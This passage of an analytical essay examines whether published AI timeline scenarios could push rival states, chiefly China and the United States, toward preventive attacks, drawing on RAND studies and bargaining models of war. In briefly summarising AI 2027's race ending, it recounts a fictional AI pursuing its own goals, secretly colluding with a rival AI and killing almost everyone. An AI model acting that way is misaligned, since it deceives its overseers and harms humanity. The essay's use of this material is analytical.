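# How published AI timeline scenarios may shift rival states' incentives toward preemptive action

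## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI timeline scenario is a published account of when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive and what will follow. Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027* (2025), narrate a dated sequence of events, while others, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), make an argument that includes dates. Several widely read ones hold that the first country to build such AI could gain power over all the others within a few years. These scenarios are mostly meant to warn readers at home, but they are public, so a government that is forecast to lose can read them too. If its leaders believed the forecast, they might decide to coerce or attack the front-runner early, while they still could. Whether publication gives them a reason to do so is mainly a question about how states behave and why they go to war.

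Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a dilemma for people who work on AI policy (*Import AI 430*, 2025). They can explain to policymakers in full how much powerful AI may change the world, or they can mostly keep quiet and hope that the machines bring stability once they arrive. Clark hesitates to explain in full because of a study at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The study found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. A thorough briefing could lead policymakers to believe this. Clark was writing about briefings, but a published scenario also reaches the rival state's officials.

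News of a think-tank report can reach a rival state within days. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, appeared on 27 August. It is not a timeline scenario, since it assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and makes no judgement about dates. It advises American policymakers to hold an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also lists military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options. By 4 September the news site Guancha had reported the strike option to readers in mainland China, in 观察者网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls it reckless in the extreme. A day later, 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) carried a response from a researcher at a Shanghai AI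 institute, under a headline that blames American anxiety.

A fuller account, 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), ran on a Chinese-language site in Canada. It noted that a think-tank report is not a government decision and quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, against the idea. But it left out an important caveat, Stokes's own warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French-language site Developpez.com, included that warning. The Chinese-language press picked up the report within about a week, but this coverage doesn't show whether anyone in the Chinese leadership read the report or believed it.

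### Terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Writers differ over what else the term includes. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), includes the ability to improve itself without human help. Because of that ability, enthusiasts expect explosive growth and new military capabilities soon after AGI arrives. Mueller is more cautious. He expects no AGI before the 2030s, and he expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years after that to absorb it. Two governments that both expect AGI could therefore still disagree about whether to fear it.

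Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Writers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and it matters for war because it could turn a lead of months into a very large gap in ability. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Much of it sits in large data centres, which an attacker could target.

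The most important term is decisive strategic advantage: a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) requires that the holder can sustain its position indefinitely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes "unrivaled dominance" over competitors who are greatly outmatched militarily, but doesn't specify how long it must last. This difference matters because a rival that expects to catch up can wait. The IAPS paper also argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not make the United States supreme, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities, and that a China that always stayed close behind would probably keep its independence.

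Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is achievable. A state that held it would have to be able to reduce the harm from retaliation to a bearable level, and nuclear powers work hard to prevent that by keeping a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. But they think that if foreign governments perceive American AI development as a severe enough threat, the risk of extreme preventive action may rise even if the advantage is unachievable. A forecast that adds to this perception could therefore raise the risk even if it is wrong.

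### Preventive and preemptive attack

Strategists distinguish two reasons for attacking an adversary that has not yet attacked. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, defines a preemptive attack as one a state launches because it believes the adversary is about to attack and that striking first is better than being struck. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. In a preventive attack, the danger is more distant, and the attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to move in the enemy's favour. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, was a preventive attack.

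RAND describes the 1967 Six-Day War as arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century; preventive wars are more common, though still infrequent. A truly preemptive attack counts as self-defence under international law, while a preventive one usually does not. Ordinary usage blurs the distinction, in part because the 2002 US national security strategy used "preemption" for striking first in general.

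Forecasts matter much more in preventive decisions than in preemptive ones. A government that fears an imminent attack has to assess forces that already exist and guess whether the enemy is about to use them. A government considering preventive war has to assess capabilities that the enemy does not have yet, which RAND calls very uncertain. It also has to judge what the rival will want years from now. According to the same study, leaders tend to base that judgement on general theories about regimes and power, with little specific intelligence. They may choose preventive war even if they think only that the enemy might attack, not that it will. A published scenario offers material for these judgements because it gives dates for future capabilities and describes how their owner behaves.

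According to Rendall and colleagues, scholars of AI and war have mostly studied narrow AI, meaning systems confined to specific tasks. Writing on whether a race to AGI could lead one state to attack another focuses mainly on prevention, which Mueller calls the pathway to conflict most relevant to that race. Preemption could become a motive late in the race. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. By then, preventive and preemptive motives would be hard to tell apart.

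The country in the lead might also attack. The study that worried Clark has two versions: Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and the one Clark quotes, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Both conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A scenario that convinces Washington that China is about to catch up therefore deserves as much attention as one that convinces Beijing that America is about to pull away.

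These two governments dominate the discussion because their countries lead in AI, compete in nearly everything else and have nuclear weapons. Taiwan is part of it because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and because, as Rendall and colleagues note, its disputed status already raises fears of a war between the two countries.

### What a worried government could do

A government that fears a rival's AI has many options besides bombing. It can begin with espionage, copying what the rival's laboratories discover. It can restrict exports of chips, or of the equipment and materials that chipmakers need. It can turn to sabotage, such as a cyberattack on a data centre or an unexplained explosion at the power station that supplies it. It can impose a blockade, using force or the threat of force to cut the rival off from chips. The most extreme option is an open strike with missiles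 or aircraft. Mueller lists possible targets ranging from chip foundries and power lines to AI models and the people who build or finance them, and includes assassination and coercive threats among the possible methods.

Mueller sorts such actions by how destructive and outrageous they are and by how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. A missile strike would be easy to attribute, but sabotage may look like an accident. A victim who cannot identify the culprit will find it hard to retaliate, so threats of punishment do little to deter sabotage.

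Mueller's definition of preventive attack covers armed force and associated means such as cyberattack, but not the tools of normal peaceful competition. It therefore excludes export restrictions and, on a natural reading, ordinary spying. If a forecast led a government to tighten its export controls, that would show that the forecast influenced policy, but it would be far from showing that the government was willing to attack. Espionage can even give a state a reason not to attack. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, collect the results and put them to better use. In that case, attacking the laboratories would destroy the results China hoped to collect.

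An alarmed government could also respond by developing its own AI faster and less carefully, without taking any hostile action. Patell and Guest mention this as another danger of the same threat perception.

### From publication to attack

For a publication to cause an attack, five things have to be true.

1. The rival's leaders notice the forecast, whether directly or through advisers and the press.
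2. It changes what they believe about the size, speed or permanence of the coming shift in power.
3. They expect the stronger state to use its power against them.
4. They think that early action would work, at a cost they could bear.
5. They would not have acted anyway.

The conditions about power, intentions and cost are the usual conditions for preventive war. They closely match the variables in the RAND study that Clark quotes: the character of the expected power shift, the effectiveness and costs of preventive strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The conditions about notice and the counterfactual are needed only because the suspected cause is a piece of writing rather than the technology itself.

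All five must hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 1 in 32. This figure only illustrates the arithmetic. Even a much smaller chance would matter if the attack could lead to nuclear war.

Patell and Guest point out that America's adversaries may be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use one to threaten their survival. These adversaries may also expect any such advantage to be temporary. Different parts of a scenario can affect different doubts. A detailed technical story makes the advantage seem possible, a date makes it seem close, and an ending in which Washington dictates terms makes American intentions seem threatening. A scenario may also have no effect.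 Rendall and colleagues think policymakers who lack concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war.

Sarah Kreps, in the RAND volume, sees the main danger as a long period of ambiguity before AGI, when states have to guess at each other's capabilities and can guess wrong. On this view, faster and more transparent development might stabilize relations by giving everyone similar expectations. It is doubtful how far this argument applies to forecasts, because a scenario can add another guess without revealing either government's capabilities to the other.

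Private companies are the main actors in many of these scenarios, but that may not reassure rival states about intentions. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, by treating the firm's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Reassurance is also difficult because promises made today may not bind a state that later becomes overwhelmingly strong (theorists call this a commitment problem), and the officials who made them may be gone.

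The practical obstacles to an attack are large. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious threshold for trying. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

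The hardest condition to establish is the counterfactual one, that a published scenario changes how a rival government would otherwise have acted. Rival governments have their own scientists and intelligence services, and they can follow what Americans say in public. Several American companies openly say they aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official inclined to worry therefore already has reasons to do so without reading a scenario. A scenario could still make a difference by alarming that official sooner, or by providing a vivid document to show to sceptical colleagues.

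No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. Bargaining models assume that leaders foresee a shift in power, and are used to work out when they would do better to fight than to wait. Military and technical analysis can help assess whether a lead would be decisive and whether an attack could stop it, and the geography of chip production affects how damaging an attack would be. Policy documents and press coverage provide some evidence of what governments have noticed, but much less of what they privately concluded. War games and survey experiments test cause and effect most directly, because researchers can change the forecast and see how decisions change, but the participants are rarely heads of government. Historical cases involve leaders who commanded actual armies, though they faced battleships or reactors rather than data centres. Where the archives are open, these cases also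 offer the best chance of finding out whether the leaders would have acted anyway.

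## What the published scenarios say about dates, decisive advantage and rivals

Four features of a scenario should matter most to a rival government. A near date leaves it little time to catch up by ordinary means. A lasting lead means it can't wait for the gap to close. Hostile use of the lead, such as disarming the rival or overthrowing its government, makes second place dangerous. And a named weak point, such as a chip factory or one enormous data centre, gives military planners a possible target. A near date without the other three features gives a rival little reason to act preemptively.

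The best-known texts have these features to different degrees. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) includes a chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings the Americans race on, and in the other they slow down to make their AI safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written essays in his own name, notably *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic has published a scenario paper, *2028* (2026). Amodei differs from the other authors in that a foreign official can assume he has seen AI systems the public hasn't.

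### Dates

Aschenbrenner expects AGI in about 2027. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027 and a superintelligence by December. Amodei (2025) wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028.

*AI 2027* is named after its authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were later, as happens when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities. Lifland's median for the superhuman programmer was 2030. Changes to their model in July 2025 made its median a year and a half later. The dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reported that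 the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

A later post, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a model simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose AI currently makes software engineers *u* times as fast, and that AI could replace them once the speedup reaches *U*. If the quantity (*u* − 1) doubles every *D* months, the wait is

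*D* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)] months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speedup of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Reaching the threshold would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts it around the middle of 2028. The result depends heavily on the current speedup, which nobody has measured well. If it is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is nearly four years. With the speedup of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait is less than ten months.

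The same forecasters compared their scenario with events and found reality moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership nationalises AI research and moves much of the country's compute to one site. The forecasters, who admit they aren't China experts, think this has not happened. The scenario's technical predictions have therefore held up better than its prediction of how Beijing would react to AI progress.

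In September 2026 Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI had begun to help build its successors. He worried that within 6–12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet. His warning is about an accident, so it gives no date for a military advantage. But a rival would infer from it that the feedback loop the other scenarios depend on has started.

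### What the lead would allow

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claims. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 or 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War, because AI would compress a century of military invention into less than ten years. The coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition deaths and 20,000–50,000 Iraqi deaths.

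Aschenbrenner extends the claim to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the warheads, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI improved itself quickly enough, he writes, even a lead of months might be enough. These are conjectures about machines that don't exist, and he concedes that unknown limits and frictions could slow progress. But a nuclear power would see in them the loss of its second-strike capability. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he also said that the stakes included "whether the CCP survives", a statement likely to alarm the Chinese Communist Party.

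The gaps in *AI 2027* are much smaller. In August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, but its AI speeds up research only tenfold, compared with 25-fold for OpenBrain's, so the gap is likely to widen. American officials wonder whether a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". By November the Chinese leader understands that the United States could easily bring about regime change in China.

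In the race ending, the Americans do not benefit from their advantage because OpenBrain's AI is pursuing its own goals. It strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 an AI that the two designed together kills almost everyone. A Chinese reader who believed this would have an even stronger reason to stop the American project. But the reader would also have grounds to think that Americans might want to stop it too, which is a reason to try diplomacy before force. The fictional Chinese leader does try diplomacy. His own country's safety researchers have frightened him, and he offers large concessions in return for a pause.

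Anthropic expects less from a lead. It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in an advantage of 12–24 months, so that China wouldn't reach the abilities of 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies would use the time to set rules for AI, and Washington would gain leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line after which one side has won for good. Such a lead isn't a decisive strategic advantage by the definition in the previous section. But the paper says the lead would grow and reinforce itself, so the distinction might not reassure a Chinese official much.

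Amodei's harshest language is about China taking the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as saying that Chinese projects in the lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. That passage is most likely to alarm readers in Washington. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how a better model would lead to military domination, given that drones also require things such as minerals, factories and trained units.

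### What the rival does

In all these scenarios, China turns to theft or evasion of export controls before it turns to force. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms or a finished AGI. He also thought China might outbuild the United States, because in a decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents copy OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. Anthropic describes smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, and large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

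Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both want Washington to close these routes, and in *AI 2027* the White House tries to. Closing them may matter more for the risk of attack than any of the dates, because a state that can no longer steal has less reason to leave the laboratories intact, as Mueller's point about espionage implies. In the scenario, hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan after China loses its last spy inside OpenBrain and new chip restrictions make the gap likely to grow. Bauschard makes a related point about Amodei's essay, that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". Washington could tighten security and export controls without anyone publishing a scenario, but the texts add a public explanation of what the lead is for.

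Aschenbrenner notes an "eerie convergence" between his date for AGI and the year by which some observers expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan. He compares Taiwan to a Berlin that held most of the world's uranium in 1960. He writes that incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", and explains in a note that there will be limited time to disable an enemy's computing clusters before that enemy gains a permanent lead. He proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. China would accept limits on AI, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. The offer is meant partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But Beijing would have to trust a promise from a country that, by his account, could by then disarm it.

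*AI 2027* has more incidents and shows both governments considering force. Chinese Communist Party officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan as early as 2026. After China steals an American model, the United States launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. Later the White House asks the Pentagon to plan missile or air strikes on Chinese data centres in case America's lead comes under threat. RAND's researchers judged this motive, preserving a monopoly, the likelier one for preventive war. Each side also has an obvious target, because by then China has concentrated more than half of its compute at a single site beside a nuclear power station, and America gets over 80% of its AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

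*AI 2027* describes no war in its race ending, but in its slowdown ending China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if it can't get that. A note in the scenario links this to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. An AI adviser warns the American president that trying to crush China could lead to nuclear war, but the president tries anyway, guessing that China may not fight. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, says a country on course to come second has a strong incentive to "flip the gameboard", perhaps by striking American data centres, though he also sees an opening for a deal.

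| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* | Amodei and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | AGI in about 2027 | Superintelligence in December 2027 | Transformative AI by 2028 |
| American lead | About two years hoped for; months might be enough | Two to three months in the race ending | 12–24 months if Washington acts |
| What the lead would allow | Destroying a rival's nuclear deterrent | Regime change in China | Writing the rules; leverage over Beijing |
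| What China does | Steals algorithms, outbuilds America | Steals a model, seeks a pause, considers war | Smuggles chips, copies American models |
| Taiwan, sabotage, strikes | Possible Taiwan war; incentive to disable enemy clusters | Threats to Taiwan, American cyberattacks, a Pentagon strike plan | Pressure through chip export controls |

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both have all four alarming features. Amodei and Anthropic give a near date and a weak point, but the weak point is China's shortage of chips, and the hostile power is China. Their texts seem more likely to harden American policy than to persuade Beijing that an American attack is coming.

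### How far forecasts disagree

Kokotajlo and his colleagues now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technology allows, with no government slowing it down, but they still disagree about dates. A third forecaster, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. This forecaster thought the group's model, which gave 70% and nearly 90%, was too confident. A reviewer in Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* accepts that AI will one day automate AI research, but expects it to take longer than the scenario allows.

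Part of the disagreement is about what to extrapolate. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of coding task they can handle, in skilled human working time. According to *AI 2027*, this doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. *AI 2027* projected that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a skilled person years. But the trend alone doesn't give a date for an automated coder, because nobody knows what time horizon that would require, or whether any finite one would be enough. For that reason, Kokotajlo and his colleagues now give more weight to how much AI speeds up engineers.

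A government could take this disagreement as a reason to wait. If AGI is at least ten years away, China has time to build its own chips, and attacking now would certainly hurt it without a guaranteed benefit. But a ministry that plans for the worst case may consider only whether the early date is plausible enough to prepare for, instead of averaging the forecasts. The early date is hard to rule out while AI is advancing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

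### Whether a scenario is a prediction

*AI 2027* is a story, and its authors could fairly object to anyone treating it as a forecast. They call it one of many possible futures and think AI progress through 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. They also say that they don't endorse many of their characters' choices and that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. Lifland explained in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole less likely to come true.

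The objection works for particular events, such as the theft in February 2027, but not for the general course of the story, because the authors call the scenario their "best guess" and describe their goal as "predictive accuracy". Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Aschenbrenner can't use the objection, since he wrote an argument and plainly wants America to act on it.

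In January 2026, AI Futures Project published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct newspaper reports of its dates. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with medians from the new model, which exaggerated how much later the forecast had moved. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently. British and American journalists missed the difference between a mode and a median, so it will probably be lost when the forecasts are translated and summarized for a busy minister. One Chinese-language account of the CNAS report had already omitted its author's main warning against strikes.

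Foreign ministry analysts should interpret the scenarios better than newspapers do, because they read war games as part of their job and know that a scenario isn't a plan. But the distinction between mode and median may not reassure them much. An official who accepts that 2027 or 2028 is one of the likelier years for a rival to pull ahead has a reason to prepare for that, whatever the median is.

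Readers may find it harder to tell whether a scenario is describing a policy or endorsing it. When the fictional president in *AI 2027* chooses to crush China, his strategy is called "We win, they lose", a phrase that a note in the scenario traces to a real proposal by the investor Marc Andreessen. The scenario uses the phrase to show where such thinking could lead, but an analyst in Beijing could reasonably take it as evidence that influential Americans already think this way.

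## Bargaining theory: when an expected loss of power makes attack pay

Even if that analyst persuaded the leadership in Beijing that the United States would soon pull far ahead and meant to use its lead, it wouldn't follow that China should attack. War harms both sides, so the two governments should be able to find a deal that each prefers to fighting. Theorists of preventive war try to explain why governments might fail to find one.

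### Why states that could bargain sometimes fight

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two players divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. A state's expected gain from a war is therefore not enough to explain why the war happened. One also has to explain why the two sides didn't settle beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting.

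Fearon thinks private information can explain some wars. States know things about their own forces and resolve that rivals don't, and they have reasons to mislead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney sees the same difficulty with AI, because satellites can show how big a data centre is but not which algorithms it is running.

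A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has secrets. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is stronger. The declining state may then prefer to fight while its odds are still good. According to Fearon, it only has to dislike the peacetime terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great leverage over the price of oil, even though it wouldn't have invaded the United States.

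A declining state may have reason to attack even if it does not think its rival is wicked. In Fearon's model, each side understands the other's motives perfectly, and the rising state presses its advantage because it can. Even sincere American assurances of good intentions would therefore not be enough to reassure Beijing. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has this weakness.

Delaney thinks superintelligence would make the problem unusually severe, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier agreement without fear of punishment. Delaney estimates that a country developing superintelligence alone would have a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage. One reader put the chance below 10%, arguing that defeating a rival's second-strike forces would be very hard. Another expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product,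 with military uses that grew too gradually to cause alarm. If governments see it that way, they will have much less reason to fight over it.

### How large and how fast the shift must be

Most shifts in power don't lead to war. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails and war follows if the shift from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total value at stake minus what the two sides together could secure by fighting.

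Suppose both states care a great deal about the future, and war would destroy a fraction *k* of the value at stake. A shift in power then leads to war when the rising state's chance of winning jumps by more than *k*/(1 − *k*) in a single period. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. A shift of 30 points in one year would lead to war, but the same shift spread evenly over three years would not, because the rising state could offset the declining state's loss each year with concessions. If war would destroy half the value or more, no jump could be large enough to cause it.

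The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore matters as much as its outcome. China might be able to bargain year by year over Anthropic's lead of 12–24 months, used to write rules and gain leverage. If China instead lost its nuclear deterrent within a few months, it would have very little time to collect any concessions.

Some concessions also strengthen the state that receives them. Powell's examples are strategic territories such as the Golan Heights. Advanced chips might be a modern equivalent, since selling them to China to placate it would also help it catch up. In later work, which Powell extends, Fearon showed that states can still avoid war by bargaining as long as each concession changes the military odds only slightly. War becomes possible when a single concession would change them a lot.

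### A worked example

A small model shows where a forecast enters the calculation. It is Fearon's model of preventive war, except that the declining state isn't sure the shift will happen. The stake is worth 1 a year, and each state values next year at a fraction *d* of this year. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*, at a one-off cost *c*, and the winner keeps the stake for good. So

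war now = *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*.

If the declining state waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1. It believes that there is a probability *q* that its chance of winning will fall by *D* next year. Whether or not that happens, the rival will then offer it just enough to keep it from fighting. Next year is therefore worth whatever a war would be worth then, or zero if fighting would be worse than giving up the stake. So

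waiting = 1 + *d* × (expected value of war next year).

Let *d* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5, *D* = 0.3 and *c* = 1. War now is worth 5 − 1 = 4. War next year would also be worth 4 if the shift hadn't happened, but only 1 if it had. If *q* is the chance of the shift, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (4 − 3*q*), or 4.6 − 2.7*q*. That is 4.33 for a leadership that puts the chance at 10%, which does better by waiting, and 3.25 for one that puts it at 50%, which does better by attacking. Attacking becomes the better choice above about 22%, so a government can gain by attacking even if it thinks the shift probably won't happen.

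| Change to the example | Belief above which attack pays |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Chance of winning would fall by 10 points instead of 30 | 67% |
| Chance of winning would fall by 50 points | 17% |
| War costs 3 instead of 1 | 44% |
| War costs 4 or more | Never |
| Declining state would win a war now with 80% probability | 11% |

These numbers are invented, so the 22% is not an estimate of anything about China, but they show which beliefs matter. A convincing technical story raises *q*, and a claim that even a lead of months might be decisive raises *D*. A scenario that points to a vulnerable site could also make an attack look easier to carry out or more likely to succeed.

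The last row of the table describes a state that is ahead and fears losing its lead. It needs less convincing to attack than an evenly matched state, because it would gain more from a war now. The cost of war would also have to be higher to rule out an attack. This agrees with the RAND researchers' judgement about states trying to keep a monopoly on AGI. In this model, if the expected shift and the cost of war are the same, a forecast that China is about to catch up is more dangerous in Washington than an equally convincing forecast of an American breakthrough is in Beijing.

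The date matters because a state can put off attacking. Suppose leaders are certain that the shift will come, but not for three years. Attacking now is worth 4, while keeping the stake for a year and then attacking is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. They should wait until the last year before the shift. A distant shift, even a certain one, gives no reason to attack today unless the rival will use the time to disperse or protect its data centres. Spreading the probability over many years has a similar effect. A 50% chance of a shift within ten years might mean only about 5% for the coming year, well below the break-even point. A scenario that names one year can lead readers to put much more of the probability on that year, and readers who mistake the most likely year for the expected one will put too much there.

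### Nuclear retaliation and attacks that only buy time

When the cost of war is 4 or more, war now is worth at most 1. Waiting is worth at least 1, because the declining state gets this year's stake and can't get less than zero afterwards. No forecast, even one of certain and total defeat, can then make attacking better than waiting. This is the simplest argument that nuclear weapons prevent this kind of war, since retaliation against cities would do far more damage than most stakes are worth.

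The result depends on the assumption that peace is never worth less than zero. Leaders who expected a dominant rival to overthrow them might value peace well below zero, and a loss of 4 from fighting might then not deter them. Rhetoric about the survival of the Chinese Communist Party is therefore more dangerous than a forecast that China will lose influence or trade. A nuclear exchange would probably also remove those leaders, so the danger is greatest if they believe they could attack without starting one.

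The example also assumes that a war settles the matter for good. Destroying data centres would not, because a rich country can rebuild them. Suppose instead that a raid costs 1 and only postpones the shift. In the example the shift costs the declining state 0.3 a year, so a delay of *k* years saves it

2.7 × (1 − 0.9^*k*)

if the shift was certain to come next year. The raid has to buy about four and a half years to be worth its cost. If the shift had only a 50% chance of coming, it has to buy almost 13. Sabotage that costs only 0.1 pays for itself at the same 50% if it buys nine months. So where attacks only cause delay, an alarming forecast is more likely to encourage hidden and cheap interference than open war. The calculation leaves out the chance that sabotage starts a war by accident.

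A rising state can also make attack less attractive by conceding more to its rival. The basic example assumes that it leaves its rival no better off than fighting would. In Powell's analysis, the most it could credibly promise is everything except what it could secure for itself by fighting. If the rising state kept only that much, and war reduced its payoff by 1 as well, the break-even belief would rise from 22% to 89%. Fearon notes that a rising state may even gain from limiting or handing over some of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let rivals take compensating territory. The equivalent for AI might be shared access to the most capable systems, or an agreed limit on compute.

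Powell describes two other routes to war that don't depend on a shift in power between states. A ruling faction may fight because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would do better to settle. And a state that expects to pay for expensive deterrence year after year may decide that eliminating the threat is cheaper. A forecast of a long and costly AI race could encourage this reasoning even if it showed neither side gaining a decisive lead.

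### Whether better information calms or alarms

Whether publication does harm depends partly on which of Fearon's two causes of war applies. If the danger is that each government misjudges the other's strength, better information should help them settle. But in his model of preventive war, the declining state attacks partly because both sides correctly expect it to lose power.

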